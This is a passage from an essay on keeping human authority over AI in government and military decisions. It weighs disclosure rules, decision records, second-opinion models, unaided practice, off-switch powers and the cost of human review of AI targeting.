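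The military rules don't fit the idea of written acceptance either, because the public had little to do with them. Officials wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it without a vote. The rules better fit the rival explanation that incumbents control their own replacement, although here the incumbents mostly want more automation. A president who wanted software to select targets would face much weaker legal obstacles than a party that wanted to run a chatbot for Congress, even though the targeting software could do far more harm.

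Law also influences acceptance. If people accept authority because it is lawful, which Weber called legal-rational legitimacy, some of the objection to a machine minister may only be that it would be unlawful. A survey experiment could test this by telling half the participants that parliament had changed the constitution to allow one. Without that evidence, the safest conclusion is that law is a separate ground for human authority, but only for as long as the law takes to change. Changing the US Constitution may take decades, and changing a Pentagon directive may take about 90 days.

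### Disclosure

Safeguards are meant to make it more likely that the official who holds the post also makes the decision. Disclosure addresses the most basic failure, that nobody outside the office knows a machine was involved. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, advises its members to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used", as quoted by Suvanto and colleagues. A British government framework also recommends that officials clearly label content made with generative AI.

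Both are advice, and the undisclosed AI text in British and Swedish parliamentary documents suggests that many people ignore it. They have some reason to, because voters dislike even AI that only assists politicians, which puts a member who labels AI text at a disadvantage to a colleague who uses it without saying so. Compulsory disclosure would reduce that disadvantage, but enforcement would depend on detectors that sometimes mistake human writing for AI text.

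A simple label also conveys very little, because it would be the same whether a minister used a chatbot to correct her punctuation or let it choose the flood plan. It would be more useful to disclose what the AI did, and to require this whenever the AI recommended the option the minister chose. No detector could enforce that rule, so it would also require records.

### Reasons and records

Questioning can expose an official who signs a plan without studying it. A committee could ask the minister to explain, without software or prepared answers, why she chose storage basins over higher walls, which town loses most from the plan, and what would have changed her mind. Someone who had studied the plan could answer, and Lazar's argument about explanations implies that the public is owed such an answer.

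But a good politician can memorise a machine's reasons as easily as a civil servant's. Engel points out that the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model, and that we trust each other's explanations largely because people have thousands of years of practice at dealing with one another. Requiring ministers to defend their choices unaided could also make decisions worse. If the best flood plan works because of interactions that nobody can summarise, a minister may instead choose one she can explain, even if it leads to £20 million a year more in damage. That might be acceptable in return for a decision people can challenge, but they should know about the extra damage.

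Another proposed safeguard is record-keeping, because memories and excuses change after something goes wrong. The Senate draft would require weapons to record data on how they selected targets, and would create a central store of records on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are much more common than disasters and involve no deaths.

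A record of what an officer opened, and for how long, can't show whether the officer thought about it. Someone independent also has to read the records. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The military's silence about its findings on Minab also suggests that good records may do little for public accountability if the institution at fault decides when to publish them.

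### A second adviser

A minister who relies on one AI system inherits its blind spots. A second system could warn her if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two models misses a serious flaw in 5% of plans. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.25% of plans. If the second model misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, both fail in 2.5% of plans, ten times as often. Engel notes that the leading models probably learn from similar data, so 2.5% seems more realistic, at least for factual errors.

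Models differ more in their values. Engel and his colleagues gave four of them dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. In two of the three dilemmas, answers from Anthropic's Claude mostly rejected intervening, while those from Gemini, Mistral and Llama mostly accepted it. When the researchers then instructed the models to reason in a particular way, Gemini followed the instructions readily, Llama hardly changed, and it was hard to get Claude to accept utilitarian reasoning as a justification for a decision. A minister who consulted only one of these models might never learn that its advice depended on a contested moral view.

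An office-holder could abuse second opinions by asking more models until one agrees. An office could prevent this by choosing the second adviser in advance and keeping both answers. Some second opinions should also come from people who have not seen the machine's recommendation, though this works only if those people still know how to do the analysis.

### Practice without the machine

Regular practice without AI is the remedy for lost skills. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, because too much time on autopilot can weaken their ability to regain control of a plane. A ministry could similarly have its hydrologists assess one flood plan in ten without AI, and a military headquarters could run part of each exercise with Maven switched off.

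Practice on real cases can harm people. If unaided hydrologists make more mistakes, the residents affected by the tenth plan have grounds for complaint. Officials could instead practise on closed cases, writing down their answers before comparing them with the machine's. This would be safer, but also the easiest item to cut from a tight budget, because the damage might not show for years.

Keeping human expertise within government departments gets less attention than disclosure or an off switch, but most of the other safeguards depend on it. If nobody in a department can judge a flood plan, the minister can't give sound reasons for one, use a second opinion or do without the AI.

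### Reserved posts and the power to withdraw

Reserving posts for humans prevents a machine from gaining formal authority. It does not stop effective authority from moving to the machine, and it may leave a person to take the blame for decisions they could not check. Reserving particular decisions for humans, as the German rule on discretion and the proposed nuclear ban do, is more promising because it at least identifies when a human has to think. That person still needs enough time and independent information to reach a different answer from the machine's.

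The last resort is to switch the system off. Rost argues that the power to do this has to be technically guaranteed and that using it must not require abilities the overseers lack. Regular drills would help because a tax office that worked without its AI for one day a year, for example, would find out which tasks stopped and how many staff it needed to restart them.

NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise stop a campaign by changing its terms. But the rule also removes one of the few outside checks on a leader who turned such a system against the public. Giving a court or a legislative committee a role in suspending the system would restore some of that check without giving a company a veto over national defence.

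### What human checks cost

The main argument against strong human checks is that they take time and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose targeting software selects 100 sites, of which 95 are valid targets. A reviewer catches three of the five errors but wrongly rejects six valid targets, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. The review is still worthwhile if hitting a wrong site is more than twice as bad as missing a valid target. That is surely true when the wrong site is a school, but it may not be when the valid target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city.

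The case for speed is strongest when the enemy has no such checks. If one side can plan and strike in minutes while the other takes an hour, the slower side may lose even though it makes fewer mistakes. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait for an officer to study each one, and Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports a similar but broader argument that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

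Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own experience to defend human judgement. In 2009 he commanded a US Army Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine decide in close combat, where a figure in a window could be aiming a rifle or hanging out washing.

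His story is good evidence that a person can take responsibility, but weaker evidence that a person chooses better, since the human decision was the one that failed. Ramos argues that machines calculate probabilities and cannot judge intent, however much data they have. Trials could test at least the practical part of that claim by comparing how often soldiers and software misidentify people in the same confusing scenes. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, where there are few civilians to confuse with the enemy. So he disagrees with the advocates of speed partly about where to use the weapons.

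Removing checks does not always make an army faster. Kane and Chaudhry criticise a Pentagon requirement to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. They argue that operators will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has had time to find out how it fails. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Careful testing before a war could save time during one, because officers who know where a system is reliable need to check it only in other areas.

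Whether a check is practical also depends on whether it causes delay. Preparing aircraft leaves plenty of time to review a fixed target, but not a mobile launcher. Commanders could therefore require full review of fixed targets and set narrow limits in advance on where and when software may act faster than full review allows. A rival would gain little by skipping the review of fixed targets.

Civil government rarely faces an enemy, but delay still hurts people. Reviewing 100,000 benefit claims for 15 minutes each would take officials 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 15 people, while claimants waited for payment. Officials could instead review every refusal and a random sample of approvals, which would put most of the effort where a mistake could leave someone without money for food or rent.

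Rivals could agree to keep the same checks, so that neither is put at a disadvantage by being careful. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want lethal autonomous weapons to be internationally regulated or banned. Compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target, and a government could switch from one to the other with a software update. Until states can check each other's promises, each will have to decide how much slower it is willing to be than an enemy that may no longer require an officer's approval.
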